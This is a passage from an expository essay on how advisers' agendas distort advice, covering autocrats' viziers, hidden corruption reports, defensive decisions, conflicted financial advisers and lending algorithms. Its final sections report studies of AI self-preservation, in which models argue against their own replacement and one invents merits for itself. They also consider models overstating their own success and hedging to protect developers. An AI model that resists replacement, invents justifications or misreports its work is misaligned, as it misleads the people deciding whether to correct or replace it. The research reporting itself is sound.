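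Forecasting is close to advice, because investors act on what analysts tell them. It is hard to say how much damage analysts' conformity does, because they end up near the consensus whether they copy one another or read the same news separately. Owen Lamont found in 1995 that economic forecasters made more radical predictions as they grew older and more established, and that these predictions were generally less accurate. Some of the caution that young forecasters adopt out of career worries may therefore improve their predictions. Nobody scores the advice of a minister's officials every quarter, as happens with analysts, so the pressure on officials depends on what colleagues and promotion boards remember.

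### Loyal viziers and protective subordinates

Rulers and senior officials often value loyalty in the people they appoint, and may give up some competence to get it. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this choice in their paper "Dictators and Their Viziers". Gehlbach, who is working on a related theory with two co-authors, calls theirs the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

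The ruler in the model worries that plotters will win over his vizier. A competent vizier is more dangerous because he can judge whether a plot will succeed. In a made-up example, half of all plotters are strong enough to overthrow the ruler if the vizier helps them, and the others fail whatever he does. A vizier who joins a successful plot gains 10, one who joins a failed plot gains nothing, and one who stays loyal receives 6 from the ruler. An incompetent vizier can't tell strong plotters from weak ones, so he expects 5 from joining and always stays loyal. A competent vizier joins only the strong plotters, and the ruler would have to give him more than 10 to keep him loyal. A ruler with many enemies may therefore reasonably prefer an incompetent vizier.

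The argument points to a weakness in Machiavelli's advice that a prince secure a minister's loyalty with honours and riches. A ruler can reward or punish a vizier only while the ruler holds power, so his promises become less valuable as his danger of losing it grows.

Other theorists reach similar conclusions. In Zakharov's (2016) *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be based on his prospects elsewhere. A capable subordinate who could find a good post under the next ruler has less reason to defend the current one. A later model by Egorov and Sonin connects the trade-off between loyalty and competence to disastrous decisions. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he values loyalty even more. Better-informed subordinates then have no chance of stopping a catastrophic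 policy.

None of this measures how much worse the advice becomes. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by a co-author of the vizier paper, describes the paper's model as a "toy model", good for showing roughly how things work but often impractical for precise estimates. The incompetent vizier is loyal to the principal but gives bad advice because he knows too little, whereas the minister's deputy knows enough but is loyal to somebody else. The two problems occur together further down a hierarchy. A general who promotes people for their loyalty to him eventually fills the ministry with officials who depend on him, and they advise a minister who did not choose them.

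The best evidence of officials protecting such people comes from an email archive leaked in December 2014. It belonged to the Communist Party's propaganda department in a Chinese prefecture, the level of government between a province and a county. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, call the place J. Prefecture and say only that it is in south central China. The department collected complaints that citizens had posted online and passed them to the provincial propaganda department, which reported to the province's leaders.

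This arrangement gives the department divided loyalties. Provincial leaders decide whether the prefecture's leaders are promoted, so they need to know about misconduct there. But the prefecture's leaders decide whether the head of its propaganda department is promoted, and these officials may also know each other from school, earlier jobs or family. In the internal promotion criteria that Pan and Chen examined from several Chinese provinces, clean government carried 30 of 350 points, more than any other item, and failing it can ruin a candidate's chances however good the rest of the record. If the department reports local corruption to the province, it can therefore end the careers of the leaders who decide its head's promotion.

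The archive held 2,768 emails from May 2012 to December 2014. Pan and Chen used hand-coding and machine learning to identify 643 monitoring reports among them, detailing 3,423 complaints. They focused on the 319 reports from January to November 2014, when the archive is fullest. Some reports went up to the province, while others circulated only within the prefecture. Pan and Chen could therefore compare the complaints the department passed on with those it thought important enough to write up but kept back. Earlier researchers had usually worked with files from a single level of government, which cannot show what the level below left out.

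The department was less likely to forward complaints to the province if they accused the prefecture government of embezzlement, graft or violence than if they concerned matters such as schools or pollution. It also protected some of the counties beneath the prefecture. It was less likely to forward accusations against counties whose officials had workplace or birthplace ties to the prefecture's leaders, and more likely to forward accusations against counties without such ties. The department thus shielded its own superiors in the prefecture, and their associates in the counties, from patrons higher up in the province.

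Pan and Chen concluded that officials dropped complaints to hide wrongdoing. According to Stanford News (2018), they first used the archive and the posts themselves to check whether officials had instead thought the complaints unreliable, based on hearsay or too unimportant for their superiors. Their case is stronger because the department's task is to report what the public is angry about, and it has no duty to establish whether a complaint is true.

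Officials mostly left out information and seldom made it up. Omission is safer because the department still sends its reports on time and every complaint in them is real. As of December 2016, none of the prefecture's officials, including those citizens had accused, had been caught up in Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign.

The study covers one prefecture in a one-party state, and outsiders don't know whether the archive is complete. It also concerns upward reporting rather than advice. The propaganda department made no recommendations to provincial leaders, but it gave them a partial account that would have led an honest adviser to the wrong conclusions.

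For the same reason, the study is a poor guide to what a province would gain by replacing its human advisers with AI ones. A program that relied on the prefecture's reports would inherit their gaps, but it could avoid them by reading the original posts, most of which were still online because the prefecture could censor only the websites it managed. The obstacle was labour, since Pan and Chen cite an estimate that finding three years of strikes in the relevant posts on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, would take 2,080 hours of human work. Language models can do much of that reading with little human labour. Pan and Chen nevertheless warn that access to data on this scale does not let rulers know everything about their own officials.

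Pan and Chen also cite a 2011 study of China's Great Leap Forward by James Kung and Shuo Chen. Kung and Shuo Chen reported that provincial leaders with more to gain from promotion were more likely to falsify data on agricultural procurement, and that this raised death rates in the famine.

### Advice that is easy to defend

An adviser who fears blame, unlike an ambitious one, mainly wants to keep what he has. The American political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He reasoned that voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, so a politician who takes 100 dollars from one group and gives 100 to another makes more enemies than friends. The ways of avoiding blame he listed include keeping an issue off the agenda, passing the decision to someone else, finding a scapegoat,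 and spending more on a failing policy to avoid admitting the failure.

Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, sorted such tactics into three groups in *The Blame Game* (2011). Presentational strategies shape the argument through methods such as excuses, spin and changes of subject. Agency strategies shift responsibility, for example by delegating an unpopular task to a body that will take the criticism. Policy strategies change what the organisation does, so that it follows a written procedure or copies others even when judgement would serve better. The finance director's eighteen-month review combines the last two, since it replaces a decision with a procedure and makes the reviewers responsible for the answer.

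Weaver and Hood wrote mainly about officeholders who make decisions, but their logic extends to advisers whenever others can see who recommended what. Suppose an untried plan works 80 times in 100 and the standard plan works 70 times. An adviser has an even chance of losing her post if she recommends the untried plan and it fails, but a one-in-twenty chance if she recommends the standard plan and it fails. She would therefore lose her post 10 times in 100 by recommending the untried plan and 1.5 times in 100 by recommending the standard one. So she recommends the standard plan, and the principal suffers ten extra failures in every 100 cases. Nobody blames her for them because nobody sees what the untried plan would have done.

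Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) tried to count such choices in *C. Y. A.*, short for "cover your ass". They asked managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past twelve months had "a defensive component". The survey defined a defensive decision as one in which the manager chooses an option that protects him or her from possible bad consequences over the option that is best for the organisation.

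The 950 managers reported that, on average, 2.5 of their ten most important decisions were defensive. Eighty per cent reported at least one defensive decision, and 17 per cent reported five or more. The pattern appeared at every level of the hierarchy. Defensive decisions were also related to how a manager's team treated failure, which Artinger and colleagues measured with eight statements, such as that a colleague who makes an error would be well advised to hide it. They identify a habit of looking for someone to blame, rather than for the cause of a failure, as a major reason for defensive decisions. However, the managers described both their teams and their decisions in the same questionnaire, so the survey can't establish which caused the other.

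The survey's figure of 2.5 may understate or overstate how often managers decide defensively. Managers passed the invitation down the hierarchy, and some did not forward it. Artinger and colleagues estimate that between 1,500 and 2,700 of roughly 20,000 managers received it. They regard the result as conservative because they suspect that managers who expected embarrassing answers were the least likely to forward the invitation, and that people under-report such decisions even when promised anonymity. But the wording biases the figure upward, because a manager can truthfully report a defensive component when self-protection played only a small part in a decision and did not change it.

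The survey therefore doesn't show that fear of blame spoils a quarter of all advice, and 25 in 100 is not a suitable value for *A* in the comparison between officials and AI advisers. Artinger and colleagues define defensive behaviour broadly enough to include recommending a second-best option as well as choosing it, but their question was about decisions that managers had made. Many of those managers were in the position of the minister rather than her advisers.

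Doctors are closer to advisers in the ordinary sense, because they recommend tests and treatments to patients who usually know less than they do. In a 2005 survey that Artinger and colleagues cite, David Studdert and others found that 93 per cent of American doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits practised some defensive medicine, such as ordering scans, antibiotics or operations with no clinical need. The share among all doctors is probably lower, but the survey shows that blame can push an adviser towards doing too much. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, some investors bought assets they thought were overpriced, because everyone else was buying them, and Artinger and colleagues count this as defensive too. In both cases, advisers protect themselves by making the choice that others will excuse, even if it is reckless for the principal.

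Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, later estimated that defensive decisions cost one organisation opportunities worth 10.8 per cent of its annual revenue. They describe this as a first estimate, made with a tool they developed themselves. Any such figure depends on guesses about what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

Fear of blame also makes the other agendas harder to control. Battini and Decarolis point out in *Defensive Administration* that a substantial part of administrative law guards against officials who serve a particular interest instead of the public's. They study the opposite risk, that officials who fear a personal loss will do nothing, or do something less useful. A rule that makes officials personally answerable for favouring a supplier may also frighten honest officials out of recommending the best one. Similarly,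 if a ministry cracks down on officials who protect their turf or faction, its officials could recommend more reviews to avoid blame.

People who seek advice also use it to avoid blame. Artinger and colleagues describe managers who have already made up their minds but hire a consulting firm anyway, so that the firm can take the blame if things go badly. The organisation would have done better to save the fee. An AI adviser that has no fear of bad press has no reason of its own to recommend a delay. But managers could use its recommendations as cover in the same way, and would have the same reason to ask it for answers they can defend.

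### When advisers believe the slanted advice

By the survey's definition, a manager who decides defensively knows which option is best and picks another. Many advisers with an agenda probably don't do this, because the agenda has already affected their judgement of which option is best. They would honestly report no defensive decisions in the survey.

Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen tested this in laboratory experiments, published in 2020 as *Bribing the Self*. Participants acted as advisers and recommended one of two investments to a client. They earned a bonus for recommending a particular one, much as a financial adviser earns a commission. The groups differed only in when they learned about the bonus, either before they examined the investments or after they had examined them and formed a view.

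Advisers who knew about the bonus from the start more often recommended the investment that paid it than advisers who learned of it after forming a view. The bonus was the same for both groups, so advisers were not simply trading honesty for money. Those who knew from the start could weigh each investment's strengths and weaknesses in a way that favoured the one with the bonus, and then give advice that they believed. Those who had already formed a view would have had to contradict it knowingly, and fewer were willing to.

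These experiments study advice directly, and they give stronger evidence of cause than surveys or archives can because chance decided which advisers learned of the bonus early. But the conditions were unlike those in a ministry, since the stakes were small, the task was short, and the adviser would never meet the client again. Officials may have to answer for advice that turns out badly, which could make them more careful or give them a stronger motive to convince themselves that their advice is sound.

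If the result carries over, choosing honest advisers, as Bacon recommended, gives less protection than he hoped, because an honest adviser may still misjudge the evidence in his own favour. Asking him whether his interests affect his advice won't help much. Having him assess the evidence before he knows which answer would benefit him would be more useful. A principal can sometimes arrange this for an outside expert by removing names from a file, but rarely for her own officials. The deputy, for example, knew what the general thought of the armoured vehicle long before he read the test results.

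## What changed when algorithms replaced advisers with conflicts of interest

Some finance firms have given computer programs work that people with a conflict of interest used to do. Every loan or share eventually makes or loses money, so researchers can compare the results. This comes closer to a direct test than a ministry can get, since a ministry can't put the same decision to an adviser with an agenda and to one without and see whose advice turns out better. If a program differed from a person only in having no agenda, the improvement would measure *A*, the error that agendas cause. In practice the program usually differs in other ways too, and much of the argument in this research is about how much of the gain comes from each difference.

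### Visitors with the wrong portfolio

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had trained visitors pose as clients of financial advisers and present different investment portfolios. Some portfolios contained mistakes that suited the advisers. For example, a client who chases returns by buying whatever has recently risen trades often, and trades can earn an adviser commission. Other portfolios ran against the advisers' interests, holding either shares in a single company or very cheap index funds, which track a whole market instead of paying managers to pick shares.

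The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that benefited the advisers. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds, whose managers pick shares and charge more for it, even on clients who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

Flattery doesn't explain this last result. A visitor who already owns index funds has in effect shown the adviser that she approves of them, so a flatterer would have praised her choice. Mullainathan and colleagues changed only the client's starting position, much as the test for pressure to please changes only the principal's opinion. The advisers agreed with clients only when agreement paid. But an adviser who sincerely believed in expensive funds would have behaved in much the same way, and the audit alone can't rule that out.

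Conflicts of interest in the investment industry cost Americans 17 billion dollars a year, according to *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), a brief by ideas42, the behavioural research group that worked on the audit. The brief puts the individual investor's loss at about 1 per cent a year, which implies that the problem affects some 1.7 trillion dollars of savings. The estimate comes from other research and attributes the whole loss to conflicts of interest.

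### Analysts who rarely recommend selling

Banks and brokerage firms employ analysts to rate shares as "buy", "hold" or "sell" for investors, but these analysts also have reasons to please the companies they rate. Executives may stop talking to an analyst who tells investors to sell their company's shares, and the analyst's own bank may hope to earn fees by arranging the company's next share issue. Feng and McVay reported in 2010 that analysts who wanted to win such business relied too heavily on the company's own guidance about its earnings. Their forecasts became less accurate, at the expense of the investors they were advising, but on average their banks appeared to gain the work.

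Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli (2022), in *Human Versus Machine*, compared human analysts with "Robo-Analysts", programs that rate shares with some help from people. An earlier draft, which its authors summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Man versus Machine* (2020), covered about 75,000 reports that seven automated firms had issued over 15 years. The programs were much less inclined to say "buy", as The Irish Times' *Who needs human analysts when you’ve got robo-analysts?* reported from the same draft:

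| Share of ratings | Human analysts | Automated analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 47% | 32% |
| Sell | 6% | 24% |

When Coleman and his co-authors compared ratings of the same stock, the automated firms were still 14 per cent less likely to have a "buy" rating outstanding and 16 per cent more likely to have a "sell", so covering worse companies can't fully explain the difference. The programs were also less likely to recommend fashionable "glamour" stocks and companies that might soon bring a bank new business. The last difference is what we would expect if conflicts of interest had been inflating the human ratings.

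However, the conflict with investment banking can't account for all of the optimism. The programs were also less optimistic than independent research firms that sell their reports directly to investors and do no investment banking. The researchers suggested that independent analysts may still make errors of judgement unrelated to money. Independent analysts may also want to keep their access to executives, as other analysts do.

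The researchers also tested whether the programs' less optimistic advice was better, by calculating what an investor would have earned by following it. They built portfolios from each group's ratings, updated them daily and measured *abnormal returns*, the gains beyond what investors would normally expect from similar shares. Portfolios based on the programs' "buy" ratings earned abnormal returns of 6.4 to 6.9 per cent a year, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 per cent for the human ratings. A later version of the paper put the difference at 4 to 5 percentage points, according to New Constructs (2021), a firm that sells automated ratings and advertises the result.

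Shares that the programs rated "sell" went on to earn positive abnormal returns, so an investor who bet against them would have lost money. The programs issued "sell" ratings four times as often as people did, which made them look more objective, but those ratings were no better than the human ones. An adviser without a conflict of interest can still be wrong, and a more balanced mix of ratings shows only that it doesn't share its rivals' bias.

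Even the gain on "buy" ratings measures more than *A*. The programs revised their ratings about once more per company per year, and they drew more on the long, complex reports that companies must file with regulators, where human analysts tended to react to earnings announcements. Some of the higher return therefore probably comes from reading more. The programs also had little influence on share prices, which rose by around 3 per cent after a human analyst's upgrade but by at most about a tenth as much after an automated one. The Indiana researchers suggest that few investors may have heard of these firms, or that investors may distrust algorithms.

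Other studies of analysts also suggest that a conflict of interest does not prove that advice is bad. *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* (Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues, 2020) found that the shares analysts label as their best ideas were more likely than others to be in client companies of the analysts' investment banks, yet had greater investment value. Perhaps banks know their clients well or choose good ones. Similarly, Grennan and Michaely found that human analysts made larger and more biased errors on stocks that AI-based research covered heavily, but traced this to a less talented pool of analysts rather than to deliberate slanting.

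### Car loans that a lender assigned at random

An experiment at an American car lender gives a cleaner comparison, because applications were randomly assigned to a program or a human underwriter. The lender, one of the ten largest in its market, buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. In 2013 it introduced a program that could approve and price loans with no human involved, and ran it alongside its underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) report in *Rise of the Machines* that each application had a 50 per cent chance of going to the program. About 2 million applications were assigned this way, and some 140,000 of them became loans.

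The human-approved loans earned the lender a profit of 26.4 per cent. The program's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2 per cent improvement. The program charged borrowers about 0.44 percentage points more interest, but they were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a 6.8 per cent reduction from the default rate on human-approved loans.

Underwriters decide rather than advise, but like officials with an agenda, they can have interests that differ from their employer's. The lender wants profitable loans. According to slides by the economist Sasha Indarte (2021), also titled *Rise of the Machines*, it paid its underwriters an average of about 41 dollars for each contract, plus a quarterly amount that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter can therefore gain by winning a loan that is bad for the lender.

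Jansen and colleagues looked for this at a threshold in the lender's rules, a *loan-to-value ratio* (the size of the loan relative to the value of the car) of 125 per cent. Above it, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for high-risk borrowers. Lenders bid against one another for these loans, and a higher rate makes a bid less likely to win, so an underwriter who wants the contract prefers a risky borrower just below 125 per cent.

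The loans that human underwriters approved just below the 125 per cent line had unusually weak borrowers, with lower credit scores, more debt relative to income and more past bankruptcies. The underwriters also gave these borrowers cheaper loans. People usually gave a discount relative to the program, and within one point of the line that discount was 0.27 percentage points larger for loans below it. After three years, the program's loans just under the line had a default rate 8 percentage points (38 per cent) lower than the human ones. The program's profit advantage on these loans rose to 7.5 points, about 28 per cent more than the human loans earned.

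Honest mistakes probably wouldn't cluster at a line in the lender's own rulebook, so the clustering is good evidence of an agenda. But Jansen and colleagues don't say how much of the overall gain came from removing agendas, and their figures suggest that the part visible at the line is modest. Their profit comparison around 125 per cent used 17,524 loans, about an eighth of the total. The program's advantage was 5.2 points greater just below the line than for the other loans in that comparison. If all 17,524 loans had had that extra advantage, it would have added about 0.65 points to the average, a quarter of the 2.7-point gain. The true share is smaller because only some of those loans were just below the line. Underwriters may also have put their commission first elsewhere, where no rule makes it easy to see.

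Jansen and colleagues also point to the complexity of the loans. They estimated how hard it was to predict default for each loan and found that the program's advantage grew with the difficulty. In their 2025 article, they reported that people and the program did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people's results fell sharply while the program's stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the program was better at processing information.

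Indarte doubts that the two causes separate so neatly, because complicated loans may also be easier to manipulate. She proposed checking whether underwriters crowded below the 125 per cent line more often with complex loans than with simple ones. She also suggested testing whether the underwriters beat the program at maximising underwriters' pay. If they did, their poor results for the lender would reflect skill used for their own benefit. Finally, she wanted more evidence that the lottery was fair, since the researchers could compare only the applicants who received loans, not those the lender rejected.

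Borrowers paid more interest under the program. Replacing the underwriter removed his agenda from the decision, but the program still served the lender's aim of making money, and did so more consistently than he had.

### Advisers who took their own advice

The audit left open whether advisers sold expensive funds because they were paid to or because they believed in them. One way to tell is to look at how advisers invest their own money, since they can't profit from commissions by giving themselves bad advice.

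Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, compared Canadian advisers' own investments with their clients'. A 2017 draft used data from two large dealers on 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013, according to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*. Advisers typically invested just as they told their clients to. They traded frequently, chased returns, preferred expensive, actively managed funds and held too few different investments, which are largely the habits that the trained visitors had encountered. The advisers' net returns, about −3 per cent a year, were similar to their clients'.

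Before fees and after adjusting for risk, the advisers earned −0.68 per cent a year, compared with 0.14 per cent for their clients. The clients' loss therefore came mostly from fees, which the advisers also paid.

An adviser might hold a bad portfolio so that he can truthfully tell clients he owns the same funds. To test this, Linnainmaa and colleagues followed advisers who had left the industry and no longer had clients to persuade. These former advisers still held expensive portfolios.

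In a 2015 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues wrote that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. But differences in advisers' beliefs explained most of the differences in their earnings, so the advisers who cost their clients the most usually had a sincere belief in expensive funds.

There are two ways to defend the conflict-of-interest explanation against this. Pay may have shaped advisers' beliefs in the first place, as the bonus did in the *Bribing the Self* experiments, and a belief acquired over years of commissions could easily persist after an adviser retires. Or the conflict may lie with the firm. A dealer that earns more from expensive funds has reason to hire people who like them and to train recruits to like them too, without needing to corrupt anyone. Both explanations are consistent with the data, but if either is right, the error is harder to remove, because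 cutting an adviser's commission would not change what he already thinks.

The Canadian study implies that removing an adviser's commission would bring the client little. Replacing the adviser with a program that recommends index funds would help a great deal, but mostly because its recommendations rest on better beliefs about investing. In the comparison between officials and AI advisers, this gain therefore belongs to competence and not to *A*. A program trained on the advisers' views would repeat their mistakes even though it earned no commission. The 1962 air-strike plan is a similar case, in which officers gave Kennedy bad advice because of what their manuals said.

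### From car loans to cabinet decisions

The lender had an aim it could write down, profit on each loan, and within a few years it knew how its loans had performed. With 140,000 loans, a difference of 2.7 points is easy to distinguish from luck. The defence minister has only one armoured vehicle to judge, its success depends on wars that may never happen, and she can't say in advance how much money a safer army is worth. Her officials' agendas may do more harm than the underwriters' commissions did to the lender, but she has no comparable way to measure that harm or to check whether a program does better.

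The crowding below 125 per cent is the finding most likely to recur in government. Many organisations require senior approval only for projects that cost more than a set limit, and an official who wants his project approved has the same reason to estimate its cost just below that limit. A program that reads every proposal could detect a cluster of estimates just below the limit, even if it gives no advice on the projects.

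Political advice also relies heavily on what lenders call *soft information*, which is hard to put into numbers, such as how a manager answers an awkward question. Indarte asked whether algorithms would do worse in lending that depends on it, such as lending to small businesses. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a company that makes such loans, where an AI model makes recommendations and human loan officers decide. The officers added more profit beyond the model's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information, and less when their interests diverged from the company's.

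A minister who consults both a program and her officials is in a somewhat similar position. Her officials know which general will resign and what a foreign government will tolerate, but they also have departments, patrons and careers to protect. If the pattern in small-business lending holds for them, she should rely on officials when their knowledge is hard to write down and their stake in the answer is small, and on the program when their knowledge is easy to write down and their stake is large.

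Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, also found that the best stock forecasts were likely to come from people and AI together. Human analysts kept up with an AI analyst when the important information required knowledge of institutions, such as what a company's intangible assets are. The AI's advantage also shrank as human analysts gained access to new data and AI tools.

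These cases differ from political advice most in the pressure to please. The rating and underwriting programs applied rules to figures, and the lender could not argue for a better result for a borrower. Their *P*(AI) was close to zero, so with equal knowledge, any agenda in the human would have been enough to justify the replacement. A language model receives the principal's opinions along with her question, and preference training may have made it more likely to agree with them. The gains in finance therefore come from the conditions most favourable to replacement, and a minister who consults a chatbot shouldn't expect the same gains.

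The audit by Mullainathan and colleagues suggests a good way to test financial advice from language models. A researcher could describe the visitors' portfolios to a model, one per session, and ask what to change. A sycophantic model would tend to praise every portfolio, including the bad ones. If a model recommended expensive funds to everyone, it might have learned the Canadian advisers' beliefs from its training text, or its developer or a sponsor might have an interest in those funds. Sound advice would leave the cheap, diversified portfolio alone and correct the others. The researcher could then repeat each session with the client sounding proud of her choices, and count how often the advice changed.

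## Whether AI advisers carry interests of their own or of others

Researchers have run experiments on language models, similar to the audit of financial advisers but with flights, software and skin cream instead of investment funds. They test the claim that a program has no self-interest, which is the premise of the case for AI advisers.

The comparison between officials and AI advisers also assumed that the model carries nobody else's agenda. Without that assumption, a principal has to count the errors that agendas cause in the model's advice too. Replacing the human then improves the advice when

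*A*(human) − *A*(AI) > *P*(AI) − *P*(human).

In the made-up example, the officials were wrong in 35 of 100 decisions and the model in 32, including 12 it got wrong by trying to please. If agendas cause 4 more errors, the model is wrong in 36, and the minister should keep her officials. These agendas could come from the model's own position, from the companies that make and run it, or from the documents it reads.

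### Asking a model whether to replace it

An official who is asked whether to abolish his own post has a stake in the answer. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, put 23 language models in a similar position. In each of their 1,000 invented scenarios, a company uses one AI system and is considering another. The model sees both systems' scores on three to five standard tests, drawn from 25 in fields such as coding, medicine and finance. The new system always scores higher on average, by up to 5 percentage points.

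The researchers gave each model every scenario twice. Once they told it that it was the system in use, and once that it was the proposed replacement. The scores stayed the same, so an adviser who cared only about the company would make the same recommendation both times, whether to switch or to stay put because the gain was too small. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the old system when it held that role, but installing the new one when it held the other. The rates varied enormously:

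| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 76.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast (without reasoning) | 77.7% |

Thirteen of the 23 models had self-preservation rates above 40 per cent. More capable models were not reliably fairer. GPT-5.2 scored highest on a set of graduate-level science questions but had the fifth-highest self-preservation rate. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1, had a rate a third as high. Since successive versions can differ this much, and developers replace their models every few months, a principal can't assume that a result for one version holds for the next.

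A model that answered at random would favour whichever role it held in 25 per cent of scenarios and recommend against it in another 25 per cent, so a rate near 25 per cent means little by itself. Grok 4 Fast favoured its own role in 77 per cent of scenarios and opposed it in none. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the figures were 55 and 1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its role in 4 per cent of scenarios and opposed it in 24 per cent, so its advice was consistent in 73 per cent of scenarios, not the 96 per cent that its low rate might suggest.

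Reluctance to switch can also be sensible, because replacing software costs a company money and means retraining staff. Migliarini and colleagues therefore added a run in which the model judged both systems as an outsider. In that role it often kept the old system when the scores were close and switched when the gap was larger. Qwen3-8B agreed with its own neutral verdict about 80 per cent of the time when cast as the replacement, but only about 22 per cent of the time when cast as the system in use. Most of the other models compared in this way showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The inconsistency therefore came mainly from resistance to being replaced, and much less from overselling the new system.

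One scenario shows how the slant enters the advice. The new system had beaten the old one on all four tests, by margins from 0.2 to 4 points. The model, playing the old system, wrote in its reasoning that the new one appeared better on every measure. It then planned to "mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention", although the scenario contained no information on any of these. Its final answer recommended keeping the old system and credited it with advantages in "integration, cost efficiency, and transparency". The procurement chief made a similar case for his vehicle. He may have believed it, but the model's notes set out the conclusion before the reasons.

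The bias was strongest when the systems were less than 2 points apart, as they were in about half the scenarios. Bad advice does the company little harm in such cases. To test whether the bias would persist when the stakes were higher, the researchers gave six models a variant in which the old system was a known security risk that more often produced malicious or vulnerable code. The self-preservation rates still ranged from 31 to 78 per cent. Miles's law describes several of these models rather well, although it predicted little about officials' advice on war.

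### Is it only role-play?

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many examples of employees defending their jobs and fictional computers resisting being switched off. A model given the prompt "you are the system in use" may continue the story as a person would write it. On this view, the experiment measures how well a model plays a part, not whether it has an interest of its own.

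Much of the evidence supports this objection. Both roles were fictional, and no answer affected whether anyone went on using the model. Models also promoted the replacement when they held that role, which a drive to keep the existing program running would not explain. Small changes of wording had large effects. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's rate fell from 77 to 48 per cent when the instructions told it to put the company's benefit above its personal interests. The rate was 68 per cent when the instructions described the new system as a refined version of the old one, and 81 per cent when they mentioned a competitor. Some small models did not recognise that "your system" meant them, and gave roughly the same advice as an outsider. Migliarini and colleagues use "self" only for the role a model holds in a given context, and say that their rate measures choices, not underlying motives.

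Two findings are harder to explain this way. When the instructions explicitly told Qwen3-30B-Instruct to accept replacement, its rate was still 32 per cent. In a further test, the researchers dropped the invented roles, addressed each model by its real name and showed it published results for real rivals. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 per cent of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, although Claude had stronger results than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite fault, accepting almost any replacement, including models with weaker results. The researchers think this may be an over-correction from safety training. A model could be playing a part here too, since it can infer from its name which company's product to speak for.

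Whether a slant comes from role-play or from something deeper makes no difference to a principal reading a single recommendation, but it matters when she looks for a remedy. If the slant comes from the role, she can remove it by asking a model that has no part in the decision, or by not telling the model which part it has. An interest of the model's own would also affect decisions where nobody had mentioned its role. Migliarini and colleagues' scenarios always state the role, so they can't show whether such an interest exists.

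Giving models more time to reason reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 70 per cent on its lowest reasoning setting to 38 per cent on its highest. Reasoning may help a model separate the scores from the role, or it may help the model recognise a test and answer accordingly. To check for the second, the researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with recognising a test in two models. Their self-preservation rates did not rise, which is some evidence against concealment. The researchers could not use this method on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model whose answers most often mentioned a conflict of interest.

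Government decisions rarely involve replacing an AI system. The armoured vehicle doesn't compete with the model, so this bias would not affect the minister's decision. It could matter more when a ministry decides whether to renew a software contract, or asks a model whether human staff should take over the model's work. It could also matter if the ministry gives its assistant a departmental role, since an assistant that the procurement directorate has introduced as its own may well argue like the directorate.

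### Grading its own work and playing safe

An adviser also reports on the quality of his own work, and an ambitious one has reason to exaggerate it. A model has no career to advance, but its training partly resembles Holmström's account of careers, in which employers judge a manager only by what they can see. If the judges in preference training see a model's answer but can't check the work behind it, they may rate a confident report of success above an honest report of failure, and training then favours overstatement. A minister who asks a model to analyse the vehicle's test data, and then asks whether the analysis is complete, relies on this kind of report.

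There is evidence that models favour their own output. Migliarini and colleagues cite 2024 work by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, who found that language models acting as evaluators systematically preferred their own texts to competitors' texts. In the replacement scenario, the old system's list of merits included cost efficiency, which nobody had measured. Neither result shows how often a model tells a user that a failed task has succeeded. A direct test would give the model tasks with verifiable outcomes, including some impossible ones, and compare its reports with the results.

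Developers have more reason to avoid blame than to seek credit for any one answer, because a harmful recommendation can bring lawsuits and bad press, while few people notice an overly cautious answer. This could lead them to train models to hedge, so that a user who needs a recommendation gets a list of considerations and advice to consult a professional. The finance director's eighteen-month review protected him from blame in the same way. In the replacement experiments, one model noted that the question might be a trick, then reasoned that "the safe answer is to recommend further evaluation".

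The idea that AI models hedge to protect their developers from blame rests on a single line of reasoning, and other findings count against it. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo (2024) found that human raters reward assertive answers, so training on their ratings should discourage hedging. Many models also recommend high-cost loans to people in financial trouble when a sponsor is involved, which a model careful to protect its developer would be unlikely to do. Researchers could test for blame avoidance by asking questions whose answers are equally uncertain but carry different legal risks for the developer. If a model hedged more on the legally risky questions, the extra caution would be serving the developer.

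### The maker's own products

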